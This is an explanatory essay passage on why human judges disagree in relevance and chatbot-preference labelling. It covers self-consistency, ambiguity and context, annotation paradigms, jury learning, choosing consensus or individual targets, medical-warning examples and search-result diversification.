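When a group splits 50-50, two judges picked at random disagree 50% of the time. If judges contradict themselves only 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.80. If they contradict themselves 45% of the time, it is 2 × (0.50 − 0.45) = 0.10. If the judges form two equal groups with equally strong but opposite preferences, each judge in the first case picks their favourite about 95% of the time, so a personal answer would suit them well. In the second case, each judge picks their favourite only about 66% of the time, and most of the split is noise.

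The second addition is an option to abstain, and α is the share of judges who use it. Repeating the question cannot measure α, because a judge who wavers and a judge who tosses a coin both contradict themselves half the time. Nor do abstentions show whether the remaining judges have settled preferences.

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule that uses both numbers. If α is above a chosen threshold, the system should ask for more information or decline to choose. If α is low and τ is above its own threshold, it should personalize. If both are low, it should treat the disagreement as noise and remove it. The first step is too crude for a working assistant. Judges may abstain because they need to know more about the request, in which case a question helps, or because the answers are equally good, in which case a question wastes the user's time. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that α doesn't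 distinguish these cases, and they show that offering separate options for "equally good" and "cannot compare" would separate them.

The tests of the rule used only synthetic data, generated from the same model as the proofs. Both thresholds were set at 0.15, and the cases were built so that each of the three responses was correct in turn. A rule that used only forced choices did little better than guessing, and only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably found the right response. These results check the mathematics, but real judges may remember their first verdict and repeat it, which would make persistent disagreement look larger than it is. A habit of ticking the first answer would have the same effect unless researchers swap the order.

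To reach 95% confidence about a single comparison with those thresholds and cases, the formula for a guaranteed correct choice requires about 36,000 single verdicts, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 verdicts with the option to abstain. These figures are deliberately cautious, and the simulations needed far fewer, but most requests will never have even a hundred judges. A developer can still use the identity to measure the average persistent disagreement across a whole class of requests. Because the identity is a simple difference, the gap can be averaged over many requests, even if each has only two judges who answer twice.

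### How consistent judges are

Researchers rarely collect the repeat labels that this requires. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research measured whether annotators agreed with themselves. One interviewee, asked about the practice, said "I don't know that that's ever been done" of checking over one's own work.

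Xu and Jurgens report another result from Abercrombie's group, that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate held for a choice between two answers on which judges split evenly, persistent disagreement would be 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50, so the split would be partly noise and partly settled difference.

Researchers can check an annotator's consistency with a small set of repeated items. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, and repeated 80 items without warning. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of them and the other on 67. The second annotator also called more items "annoying" in a batch labelled on a later day. A shift like that moves all of an annotator's labels in one direction, so averaging over more items will not remove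 it.

Some changes of mind are systematic. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function in the story, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The labels followed much the same sequence both times, but the point where each function started differed by one step. One reader and three myths are too few for a general claim, but the case conflicts with the assumption that two verdicts by one person are independent draws from a fixed tendency. In relevance judging, a person who learned something between two verdicts would also look noisy, even though the later verdict was better informed.

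The largest recent evidence comes from ratings of chatbots. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings, a person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the researchers picked three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. An annotator's scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one version of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

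They then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently, and sorted them by the likely cause:

- In 25 cases, there was nothing to have an opinion about. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, from whatever came to mind. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
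- In four, the person seemed to have misread or misunderstood the task.
- One looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

The researchers chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the counts do not show how common each cause is among ratings in general. The counts do suggest why an option to abstain is useful. Many people will rate a greeting if instructed to, and Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the results dramatically.

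Removing inconsistent annotators also changed the results in PluriHarms, reversing the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent ratings did not cancel out as random noise would. The consistent half were not necessarily right, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency may therefore also remove more permissive people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the data.

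### Consistent judges who read the request differently

In Saravanan and colleagues' model, a judge's stable tendencies include how the judge interprets the task. Suppose two judges compare answers to "What is a transformer?" An electrical engineer always chooses the answer about voltage, and a programmer always chooses the one about neural networks. Their persistent disagreement is as high as it can be, but they don't differ in taste, because they would choose the same answer if they knew which transformer the person meant. Likewise, the Brazilian auditors who interpreted "rules of procedure" differently could each have given exactly the same grades a second time.

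Annotators can also understand the criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so having them label the same items again cannot reveal the misunderstanding.

A further test is to supply the missing information and see whether disagreement falls. Suppose that, of the ten people who typed the same request, six want A, three want B and one wants C. Each gives the same answer when asked again, which rules out label noise. The researchers then tell them all which meaning to assume. If all ten now choose A, the cause was ambiguity. If the split is still six, three and one, they have different preferences or different standards for a good answer. The added information must clarify what the request means without telling people what to prefer.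 If the researchers also said "assume that you like short answers", people might agree only because they were following the same description, which would leave their own preferences unknown.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, ran a test of this kind with chatbot answers. They first used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 requests from five chatbot test sets, allowing several labels for each request. It labeled 2% as having more than one meaning, 18% as missing essential information, 19% as subjective and 76% as open-ended. Judges therefore more often lacked a fact about the user's situation or wishes than the meaning of a word.

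The researchers supplied context about the user as pairs of questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?" the context might include "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". LLMs wrote the contexts, so they didn't describe real users, though human checkers found about 76% of the questions important. Three people then compared each pair of model responses, for 100 requests and three pairs of models. The researchers measured agreement as the share of verdicts that matched the majority.

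| Models compared | Agreement without context | Only the judges had the context | Models and judges had the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

The middle column is the cleanest test because the judges had more information but the answers were unchanged. Agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The only significant gain for human judges, 8.7 points for Claude and Llama, came when the models had also rewritten their answers to fit the context.

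Even these modest gains may not all come from the context. Judges who were given the context checked each answer against every detail of it before choosing, so they also had a checklist that the others lacked. Random guessing also scores high on this measure. Three judges who guessed would average 75% if they never called a tie, and 63% if they were equally likely to choose the first answer, the second or a tie. The judges without context scored within that range, which suggests that many of the answers were hard to tell apart.

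LLM judges reacted more strongly than people did. When only the judges had the context, their agreement rose by 8 to 11 points, and all three gains were significant. They also switched from preferring Gemini's answers to preferring GPT-4o's, while people kept preferring Gemini's until the models rewrote the answers. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLMs may check stated requirements more systematically. If so, an LLM judge would overstate how much the same information would increase agreement among people.

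Asking judges for their reasons can also show how they read a request. In the same study, judges explained each verdict, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations. Explanations based on surface features such as style, tone or length were 5 to 7 percentage points less common when judges had context. Without context, some judges apparently relied on style because they could not tell which content would suit the user. Reasons can reveal differences in interpretation that repeated judgments would miss, although people may invent a reason after choosing.

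### Reasons and a second look in the VariErr data

The VariErr dataset combines written reasons with a later check. It covers inference between sentences, not relevance. Four annotators labelled 500 items according to whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. Two months later the same four saw everyone's labels and explanations, without being told whose they were, and judged whether each made sense.

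Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to compare two models of disagreement. In the shared-truth model, each item has one correct label, and whether an annotator gives it depends on the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits and passing influences such as tiredness. In the individual-truth model, each annotator may also have a stable reading of their own, so two people can give different labels and both correctly report what they believe.

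The shared-truth and individual-truth models need different definitions of an error. For shared truth, Chew and colleagues treated the label with the most second-round approvals as correct and counted labels that differed from it as errors. For individual truth, they counted cases where annotators later rejected their own label and explanation. They also built a diagnostic from all the second-round verdicts to estimate what affects whether one annotator accepts another's label. The table gives the variance from each source on the statistical model's log-odds scale. Within each column, a larger figure means the source matters more.

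| Source of variation | Errors against the shared label | Rejections of one's own label | Acceptance of any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| The annotator who wrote the label | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| The annotator who judged it | | | 1.16 |
| The particular pair of annotators | | | 0.23 |
| The "trial" | 0.05 | | |

When annotations were measured against the shared label, errors depended mostly on the item. Items for which the annotators had accepted more than one label had about nine times the odds of an error. That figure is partly circular, because when two labels are acceptable, annotators will sometimes choose the one that doesn't count as correct. Chew and colleagues also scored each annotation in two ways and treated the scores as two trials. Nobody labelled an item twice, so the "trial" figure is not evidence of noise over time.

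Whether annotators rejected their own labels depended heavily on the annotator and very little on the item. They typically rejected about 7% of their own labels, and the odds of rejection were about a third lower on the ambiguous items. Annotators who had chosen one of several acceptable labels mostly stood by it, which fits the idea of individual truths. The large variance between annotators is weaker support, because it shows only that some people reject their own work more often than others. Those who reject more might have been more careless at first or stricter later, without interpreting the sentences differently.

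The diagnostic has two ideal patterns. If there is one shared truth, the item should matter far more than anything to do with the annotators. If there are individual truths, the label's writer and the particular pair should matter far more than the item. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better, but their figures fit neither pattern well. The item's variance of 0.94 is far above the 0.02 for the writer and the 0.23 for the pair, and the largest variance, 1.16, reflects how strict each annotator was when judging labels.

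The pair effect is the most direct sign that some annotators shared a way of reading, but it comes from only four people. The 16 pairs include each annotator's verdicts on their own labels, so part of the effect may come from annotators finding their own reasoning convincing. Chew and colleagues add that two annotators can agree regularly because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.

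## Deciding which differences to reproduce and which to suppress

Two people rate the same web pages, and each gives the same ratings again a month later. One marks down long pages because she prefers short ones. The other marks down pages by women because he thinks women know less about the subject. Both differences count as persistent disagreement, so a rule that personalizes whenever persistent disagreement is high would reproduce both.

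Measurements can show how stable a difference is, how many people share it and sometimes what causes it, but whether a system should reproduce it is a value judgment. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which deals with political texts, separates disagreement that better task design can reduce from disagreement that correlates with annotators' party, race or gender, and treats the second kind as a genuine difference in evaluation rather than an error. But prejudice often correlates with party, race or gender too, so such a correlation does not show that a system should reproduce the difference.

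### Collecting opinions or applying a rule

Developers face this choice as soon as they write instructions for judges. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, people are asked for their own views, as in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they are all asked to apply a single view written into the guidelines. To show the contrast, the researchers gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators.

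| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than the question about personal feelings, probably because people without detailed guidance relied on their own views. Relevance judges often lack detailed guidance too. The Brazilian auditors, for example, had definitions of the grades but decided for themselves what each query meant. Röttger and colleagues think such partial guidance is a mistake, because the resulting labels are neither a proper survey of people's views nor a consistent application of one view.

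But a proper survey is expensive. They estimate that getting a representative spread of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and mention one project that recruited 641 people to label 15 items.

High agreement among annotators also does not show that a rule is good. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to make their annotators agree. The scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have chosen.

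### What follows from each source of difference

In most cases, it helps to ask whether the difference would remain if the person knew the facts relevant to the request, and who would bear the consequences if the system reproduced it.

| Source of difference | Suitable target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Consensus of several verdicts | Nobody stands by a slip |
| Missing context | The individual's judgement, once the system has the context | Judges who assume different facts are answering different questions |
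| Expertise | Consensus of people who know the subject, for the facts; the individual's judgement, for how to explain them | Extra votes do not make up for missing knowledge |
| Practical need | The individual's judgement | The same fact can help one person's task and not another's |
| Taste | The individual's judgement | No fact would settle the matter, and the user lives with the result |
| Moral or political values | The individual's, for choices about their own life; the distribution, for reporting opinion; an agreed rule, where others bear the consequences | People can know the same facts and still differ |
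| False belief | The individual's informed judgement | The belief works against the user's own aims |
| Prejudice | A shared rule that keeps it out of decisions about other people; the distribution, only for studying it | The people it harms have no say in the verdict |

Slips are clearly differences to suppress, but they explain less of the disagreement than developers might hope. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. A majority vote meant to remove slips would therefore mostly remove disagreement that isn't pure error. A safer check, which Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) recommend in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, is to include a few items so clear that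 no reasonable person could disagree, and see who gets them wrong.

The context that judges lack may include what the label is for. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than that it matched the description. A relevance judge might similarly hesitate over a page if the label will decide whether a sick person sees it.

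If the average label counts as the truth, anyone whose labels are far from it is biased in the statistical sense, so an expert can look like a bad judge. Fleisig and colleagues warn that developers confuse this kind of bias with prejudice. The outlier may know more than the others, and then the average may be the label that reflects prejudice.

Preference datasets often mix differences in taste with other kinds of disagreement. Xu and colleagues give two examples from the same dataset. In one, a user asked for recipes for five blue cocktails, and one annotator preferred a reply that went straight to the recipes while another preferred a chatty introduction. In the other, a user asked whether a language model would need a body to be sentient, and one annotator preferred a flat "no" while another preferred a reply that called the question open. A system can present the recipes in the style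 each user prefers, but it should not adjust its certainty about sentience to suit each user, because how open that question is does not depend on who asks.

A user's demographic group is a weak guide to their tastes and values. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites evidence that models often gain more from learning how individual annotators behave than from learning group patterns. Xu and Jurgens add that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did.

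When people's values differ, the right target depends on the use. If someone avoids meat on principle and asks where to have dinner, the system should suggest vegetarian restaurants, because the dinner is for her. A summary of public opinion about eating meat should report the spread of views. A forum that removes abusive posts about farmers needs one rule, because all its members read the same posts.

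Whether a system should reproduce a prejudice depends partly on the consequences. A man who distrusts women's work mostly harms himself when he is looking for something to read, and he would probably want the pages women wrote if he knew they were accurate. When he is ranking job applicants, he harms the women who applied. In that case, neither his sincerity nor the number of people who agree with him is a reason to copy his judgments.

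One request can involve several of these sources of disagreement. Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement as noise in tasks with an observable answer, such as counting a name in a document, and as information in tasks that draw on personal experience, such as recognising sexist language. But often a single choice can't suit a whole task. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) describes a public-health rating task that combines factual knowledge, difficult concepts and social differences. A system that answers health questions has to choose a target for each part of its answer.

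### Arguments for the three targets

The individual target has the most direct justification, because relevance is relevance to someone. The user has the problem, knows things about it that nobody else does and usually lives with the result. Following the user also respects purposes that other people find odd, such as those of a collector who wants misprinted stamps. Kraus and Kroll conclude that if users need to agree with a system's decisions, developers should train and test it on data that represent those users' preferences.

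However, what users want at the moment may be a poor guide to what they care about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferences change as people learn, and that people adapt to their surroundings even when these are oppressive or addictive. Relying on users' informed judgement handles changes that come from learning, because the later preference rests on better information. It helps less when values change for other reasons. Someone who converts to a religion may lose interest in much of what they used to read, and no fact shows whether the system should follow their earlier preferences or their later ones.

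Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have a system meet the standards of a role instead of satisfying preferences. On their account, a good assistant stays unsure about what the person wants and leaves hard choices to them. It puts the person's values before a passing request and may refuse to harm others. It still has to learn the person's preferences because it needs them to do its job. People who rate chatbots already apply such standards when developers ask which reply is more helpful or more truthful, rather than which one they would enjoy.

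An assistant's role settles some questions of relevance. A booking assistant can leave out a restaurant owner's tax dispute, while a journalist's research assistant probably can't. But this works only to the extent that people agree on what a role requires, and "general-purpose assistant" is a new and vague role.

A consensus target gives people shared facts. Two voters who ask when the polls close should get the same time, whatever either would like to hear. A shared standard also makes results comparable, protects users from one judge's mistake and supports equal treatment. If two people ask which benefits they can claim, a system that leaves out housing support for one of them because it predicts they aren't interested may cost that person money.

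A consensus can be wrong, especially when most of the people behind it know little about the subject and lose nothing by being mistaken. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) studies offensive posts, where the group that a post attacks may make up a small part of the annotators. Members of that group usually know more about the harm, and they are the ones who suffer it. The paper's model predicts which group a post targets and then how annotators from that group would rate it. Its average error in predicting the group's mean rating was 0.59 on a five-point scale, against 0.76 for a model that did not account for who was rating. A site could use such predictions to send a post to human moderators when the group and the majority seem to disagree.

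Majority votes can also contradict one another, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes. Suppose that a page counts as relevant only if it is both up to date and reliable:

| | Up to date? | Reliable? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority finds the page up to date, reliable and irrelevant.

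Supporters of a shared standard can reply that it need not come from an equal vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom a decision could harm, or a veto to those with a special claim, such as copyright holders when most users would enjoy copies of their work. They also distinguish the rule for combining verdicts from the standard of what is right, so a developer can use majority votes as a convenient guide and drop them where they mislead. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and the members of a minority do not all agree. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein say that predicting a group's ratings is no substitute for including its members.

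A distributional target postpones the choice and keeps minority views on record, such as those of the four people in ten who wanted B or C. Xu and colleagues go further and call variation in judgement a *Selbstzweck* (an end in itself) because it embodies the diversity of human values. In their view, developers should preserve it whether or not it makes a model perform better.

This goes too far if it covers every difference. Xu and colleagues exclude slips and misread instructions, though they admit these are hard to separate from real variation. Their test would not exclude a sincere prejudice, and respecting people who hold different values does not require a system to repeat everything they believe. A distribution also doesn't settle which answer to give when there is room for only one. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissents. A search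 assistant could likewise give one answer and mention another.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, offer a way to choose one answer and state whose views decided it. They tested it on comments that may be toxic:

1. A model learns to predict how each of about 17,000 annotators would rate a new comment, using the text, that person's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to.
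2. Whoever runs the system describes a jury, for instance six women and six men with a stated mix of political views.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each.
4. It returns the rating of the median jury, so a few unusual juries have little effect.

Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries that reversed, on average, 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversed comments were more divisive, with pairs of annotators disagreeing 46% of the time, compared with 37% on the others.

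With a simpler jury that just averages verdicts, the targets become different choices of weights. If *w*(*u*) is the weight of person *u*, and the weights add up to 1, then

score(*q*, *d*) = Σ *w*(*u*) *r*(*u*, *q*, *d*)

Weighting everyone's judgments equally gives an ordinary consensus. Putting all the weight on the current user gives the individual target, and a jury of people who share the user's situation lies in between.

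Gordon and colleagues concede that racist jurors would produce a racist system, and that a platform might use its jury to avoid blame. They propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries, let the public try out other juries, and hear challenges to their choices, as US courts hear complaints that a lawyer removed a juror on improper grounds. These measures make the choice of jurors visible but do not establish which choice is right.

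### A patient who thinks a warning is irrelevant

Taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, raises the risk of serious bleeding. A woman who takes warfarin asks an assistant how much ibuprofen she can take for a bad back. She adds that she doesn't need the usual warnings, because ibuprofen can't be dangerous if supermarkets sell it.

She judges the interaction irrelevant, so *r* is 0. But she wants to get rid of the pain without ending up in hospital, so she would want to hear about the interaction if she knew how serious it could be. Her informed judgement *r*\* is 1, so the warning stays.

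The same test lets the system tailor much of the answer to her. If she is a nurse, she may want to know how the drugs interact, and if she reads with difficulty, she may want two plain sentences. If she drives for a living, she will want to be told early which other painkillers cause drowsiness. These differences would remain after she learned about the interaction, because they come from her background, work and tastes rather than from a mistake.

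A patient's informed judgement concerns which facts bear on her decision, and she still makes the decision. A patient near the end of life might hear a warning about bleeding and still prefer pain relief to a lower risk, but the warning was relevant to her too.

UK law on consent to treatment similarly combines a shared standard with an individual one. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not told her of the roughly 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

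Either condition is enough. What a reasonable person would care about sets a shared minimum for disclosure, and what the particular patient cares about can add to it. Most patients might not care about a slight risk of a hand tremor, but a violinist would, so the court refused to reduce materiality to percentages. It also said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information they cannot grasp. Doctors therefore have to word a warning to suit the patient, even when they must give it whoever she is.

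The court also said that a patient may decline to hear about risks, and that the doctor then has no duty to discuss them. But the woman on warfarin declined because she believed there was no danger. An assistant can tell her in one sentence that the combination can cause serious bleeding and that she should speak to a doctor or pharmacist before taking it. Reading this takes only a few seconds if she already knew, and she can then decide whether to hear more.

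Professional opinion helps to set the list of reasonable treatments, while the patient's situation and concerns help to determine which risks of those treatments matter. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch v Forth Valley* (2023), a doctor had not mentioned anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen, because she did not think them a reasonable treatment for a patient without relevant pain or a clear diagnosis. The court found no breach of duty because a responsible body of medical opinion supported the doctor's view.

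### Who decides what counts as an error

All this assumes that someone can tell a false belief or a prejudice from a legitimate difference. A critic will say that whoever calls a view an error is imposing their own. The doctor in *Montgomery*, for example, thought she was protecting her patients from a mistake when she kept quiet about the risk. She believed that most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests.

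One reply is that informed judgement holds users only to their own aims. The woman on warfarin can read the warning, check it and say whether it mattered to her. This answers the critic when the system adds a fact, but not when it leaves one out, because users cannot object to an omission they never notice. Informed judgement therefore supports adding facts much better than removing them. The court similarly allowed doctors to withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, but not to withhold it to prevent a choice they consider unwise. This distinction is harder to apply to search results, where moving one page up pushes another down.

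Developers can also write down their standard. Röttger and colleagues note that people can read and challenge written guidelines, which they cannot do with an unstated view. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guidelines annotators used for each item, so a critic could trace a disputed label to a particular rule. This helps people find an imposed view but gives them no power to change it. Röttger and colleagues also warn that marginalised people may be ignored if they have no part in choosing which belief to write down.

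Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate the standards. If they cannot agree, each can use a system that follows their own goals, provided it has little effect on anyone else. For systems that affect others more, they suggest, among other options, using the standards that people would hypothetically agree on. That raises the critic's problem again, because someone has to estimate what others would accept.

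The critic has no neutral alternative, though. Treating every view as equally correct would give the belief that supermarket drugs are harmless the same weight as the evidence about bleeding, and the patient would bear the consequences. A developer who calls a view an error still owes people reasons, because the lack of a neutral alternative doesn't prove that any particular label is right. Clinical evidence can supply those reasons for a drug interaction, but moral views rarely have anything comparable, so it is usually better to let people follow their own values in their own lives and to negotiate rules for what affects others.

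## Covering a range of needs when the user's own is unknown

A developer may know how needs vary among the people who send a request without knowing the current user's need. In the example of the ten people, search logs might show the split of six, three and one between A, B and C, but not which group a first-time visitor belongs to. The system can then sample an answer in proportion to those shares, cover several needs at once, or ask the user.

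### Sampling, covering and asking

Sampling picks each visitor's answer at random, with probabilities that match the share of visitors who want each answer: 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. The 60% of visitors who want A therefore get it 60% of the time, and the same holds for B and C at their own percentages. On average, sampling serves 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46% of visitors, while giving everybody A serves 60%.

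Whatever the shares, sampling answers in proportion to them serves no more users on average than always giving the most popular answer. The fraction of users that sampling serves is the sum of the squared shares. Each square is at most the largest share multiplied by the share in question, and the shares add up to 1, so the sum can't exceed the largest share, which is the fraction served by the most popular answer.

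Sampling still has uses. Someone who wants B gets it 30% of the time instead of never. If they can ask again, their chance of seeing B within three independent tries is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A developer who shows only A also can't learn from clicks that demand for C is growing.

A list with one item for each need serves all ten people. With the most popular item first, they read an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 items to find the one they need. A question such as "Do you mean A, B or C?" also serves all ten if everyone replies, but everyone has to make some effort, including the six who would have been happy with A.

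To compare the list, the question and A alone, we can score a satisfied user as 1, then subtract *k* for each unwanted item the user reads and *c* for answering a question. On average, the list scores 1 − 0.5*k*, the question 1 − *c* and A alone 0.6. The question beats A alone if *c* is below 0.4, and beats the list if *c* is below 0.5*k*. A list is usually best for links and one-line facts, which are quick to skip. A question is better if each answer is a long report, or if the system can act only once, as when it books a flight. A alone is best when there is no room for a list and one need is much more common than the others. If 95 in 100 users wanted A, for example, the question would beat A alone only if *c* were below 0.05.

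### Relevance to a random user

To build a good list, a system needs an estimate of how likely each item is to satisfy whoever is asking. Most test collections offer only one assessor's grade for each item. Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, turn that grade into a probability. In their model, a random user finds a result either relevant or not, and an assessor's grade is evidence about which. For each grade, the model needs only the probability that a random user finds a result relevant when an assessor has given it that grade.

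Researchers can estimate these numbers by having a second assessor judge some of the results. In the paper's illustration, two assessors each grade the same 20 documents as 0, 1 or 2. Between them they give the top grade ten times, and in four of those cases the other assessor gives it too. So if one assessor gives a document the top grade, the estimated chance that a random user would do the same is 4 in 10. The chance that a random user would give the top grade is 5 in 17 if the assessor gives the middle grade, and 1 in 13 if the assessor gives the bottom grade.

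Demeester and colleagues estimated the same probabilities for web pages that students had graded for a TREC task in 2013:

| Assessor's grade | Random user would give the top grade | Random user would find it at least slightly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 53% | 93% |
| Highly relevant | 27% | 88% |
| Slightly relevant | 4% | 46% |
| Not relevant | 1% | 8% |

Using these probabilities can change which system looks better. Suppose a page satisfies a user only if that user would give it the top grade. One system returns two top-graded pages and eight irrelevant ones, and another returns one top-graded page and nine highly relevant ones. By number of top grades, the first system wins two to one. But a random user can expect 2 × 0.53 + 8 × 0.01 = 1.14 satisfying pages from the first system and 0.53 + 9 × 0.27 = 2.96 from the second.

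The random user is only as realistic as the assessors. The first group of students wrote descriptions of what they wanted and the second group judged by those descriptions, so the table shows how much people disagree when they share a description of the need. People who had merely typed the same query would probably disagree more. The probabilities also combine assessors' mistakes with real differences between them. For one set of Chinese queries seeking a particular site, when one assessor gave a result the top grade, another did so only 7% of the time, which Demeester and colleagues took as a sign that something was wrong with the judgements.

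### Where ranking by probability fails

The obvious way to rank documents is by their probability of relevance, highest first. This is the probability ranking principle, which Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, call the "bedrock" of retrieval research. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds under certain assumptions and can fail without them, mainly because it treats each document independently of the rest.

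*Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (Li and Zhang, 2013) retells William Cooper's counterexample to the principle of ranking documents by their probability of relevance. Of 150 users who send the same query, 100 would be satisfied with any one of documents 1 to 9, and the other 50 only with document 10. Each of the first nine documents has a 2 in 3 chance of satisfying the next user, and document 10 has a 1 in 3 chance. The principle therefore puts document 10 last, and 50 people must get through nine useless documents to find it. On average, users reach a satisfying document at position (100 × 1 + 50 × 10) / 150 = 4. Moving document 10 to second place reduces the average to (100 × 1 + 50 × 2) / 150 = 1.33, and the first document still satisfies the other 100 users.

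The principle does suit someone who wants as many relevant documents as possible, such as a patent searcher. In *Less is More*, Chen and Karger (2006) note that it is provably optimal for that goal, but trying to return many relevant documents can reduce a user's chance of getting even one. They instead choose each document as if the user had found none of the earlier ones relevant. In Cooper's example, a user who isn't satisfied by document 1 must belong to the group of 50, so document 10 is certain to be relevant and goes second.

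To cover a range of needs, developers need to know which documents appeal to the same people. Better estimates of each document's relevance to a random user would not provide this information. If two documents each suit half of all users, both have a 0.5 probability of relevance whether they suit the same half or opposite halves, but showing both helps only if they suit opposite halves.

### Choosing a list that covers several needs

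Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, build that information in by sorting needs into categories. Let P(*c*) be the share of users whose need is in category *c*, and let V(*d*, *c*) be the probability that document *d* satisfies such a user. The chance that a list *S* contains something useful is then

P(*S*) = Σ P(*c*) × [1 − Π (1 − V(*d*, *c*))]

where the sum runs over categories and the product over the documents in the list. The product is the chance that every document fails a user with need *c*, assuming that the documents succeed or fail independently of one another.

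Finding the best list is hard in general, so the method builds the list one document at a time and always picks the document most likely to satisfy a user whom the earlier documents did not satisfy. In the paper's example, 70% of users have one need and 30% have another. The three best documents for the larger group satisfy its members with probabilities 0.50, 0.20 and 0.15. The smaller group has three documents that each satisfy its members with probability 0.33.

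| Place | Gain from the larger group's next document | Gain from the smaller group's next document | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.350 | 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.099 | Larger group |
| 2 | 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.070 | 0.099 | Smaller group |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.066 | Larger group |
| 4 | 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.042 | 0.066 | Smaller group |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.135 × 0.33 = 0.044 | Smaller group |

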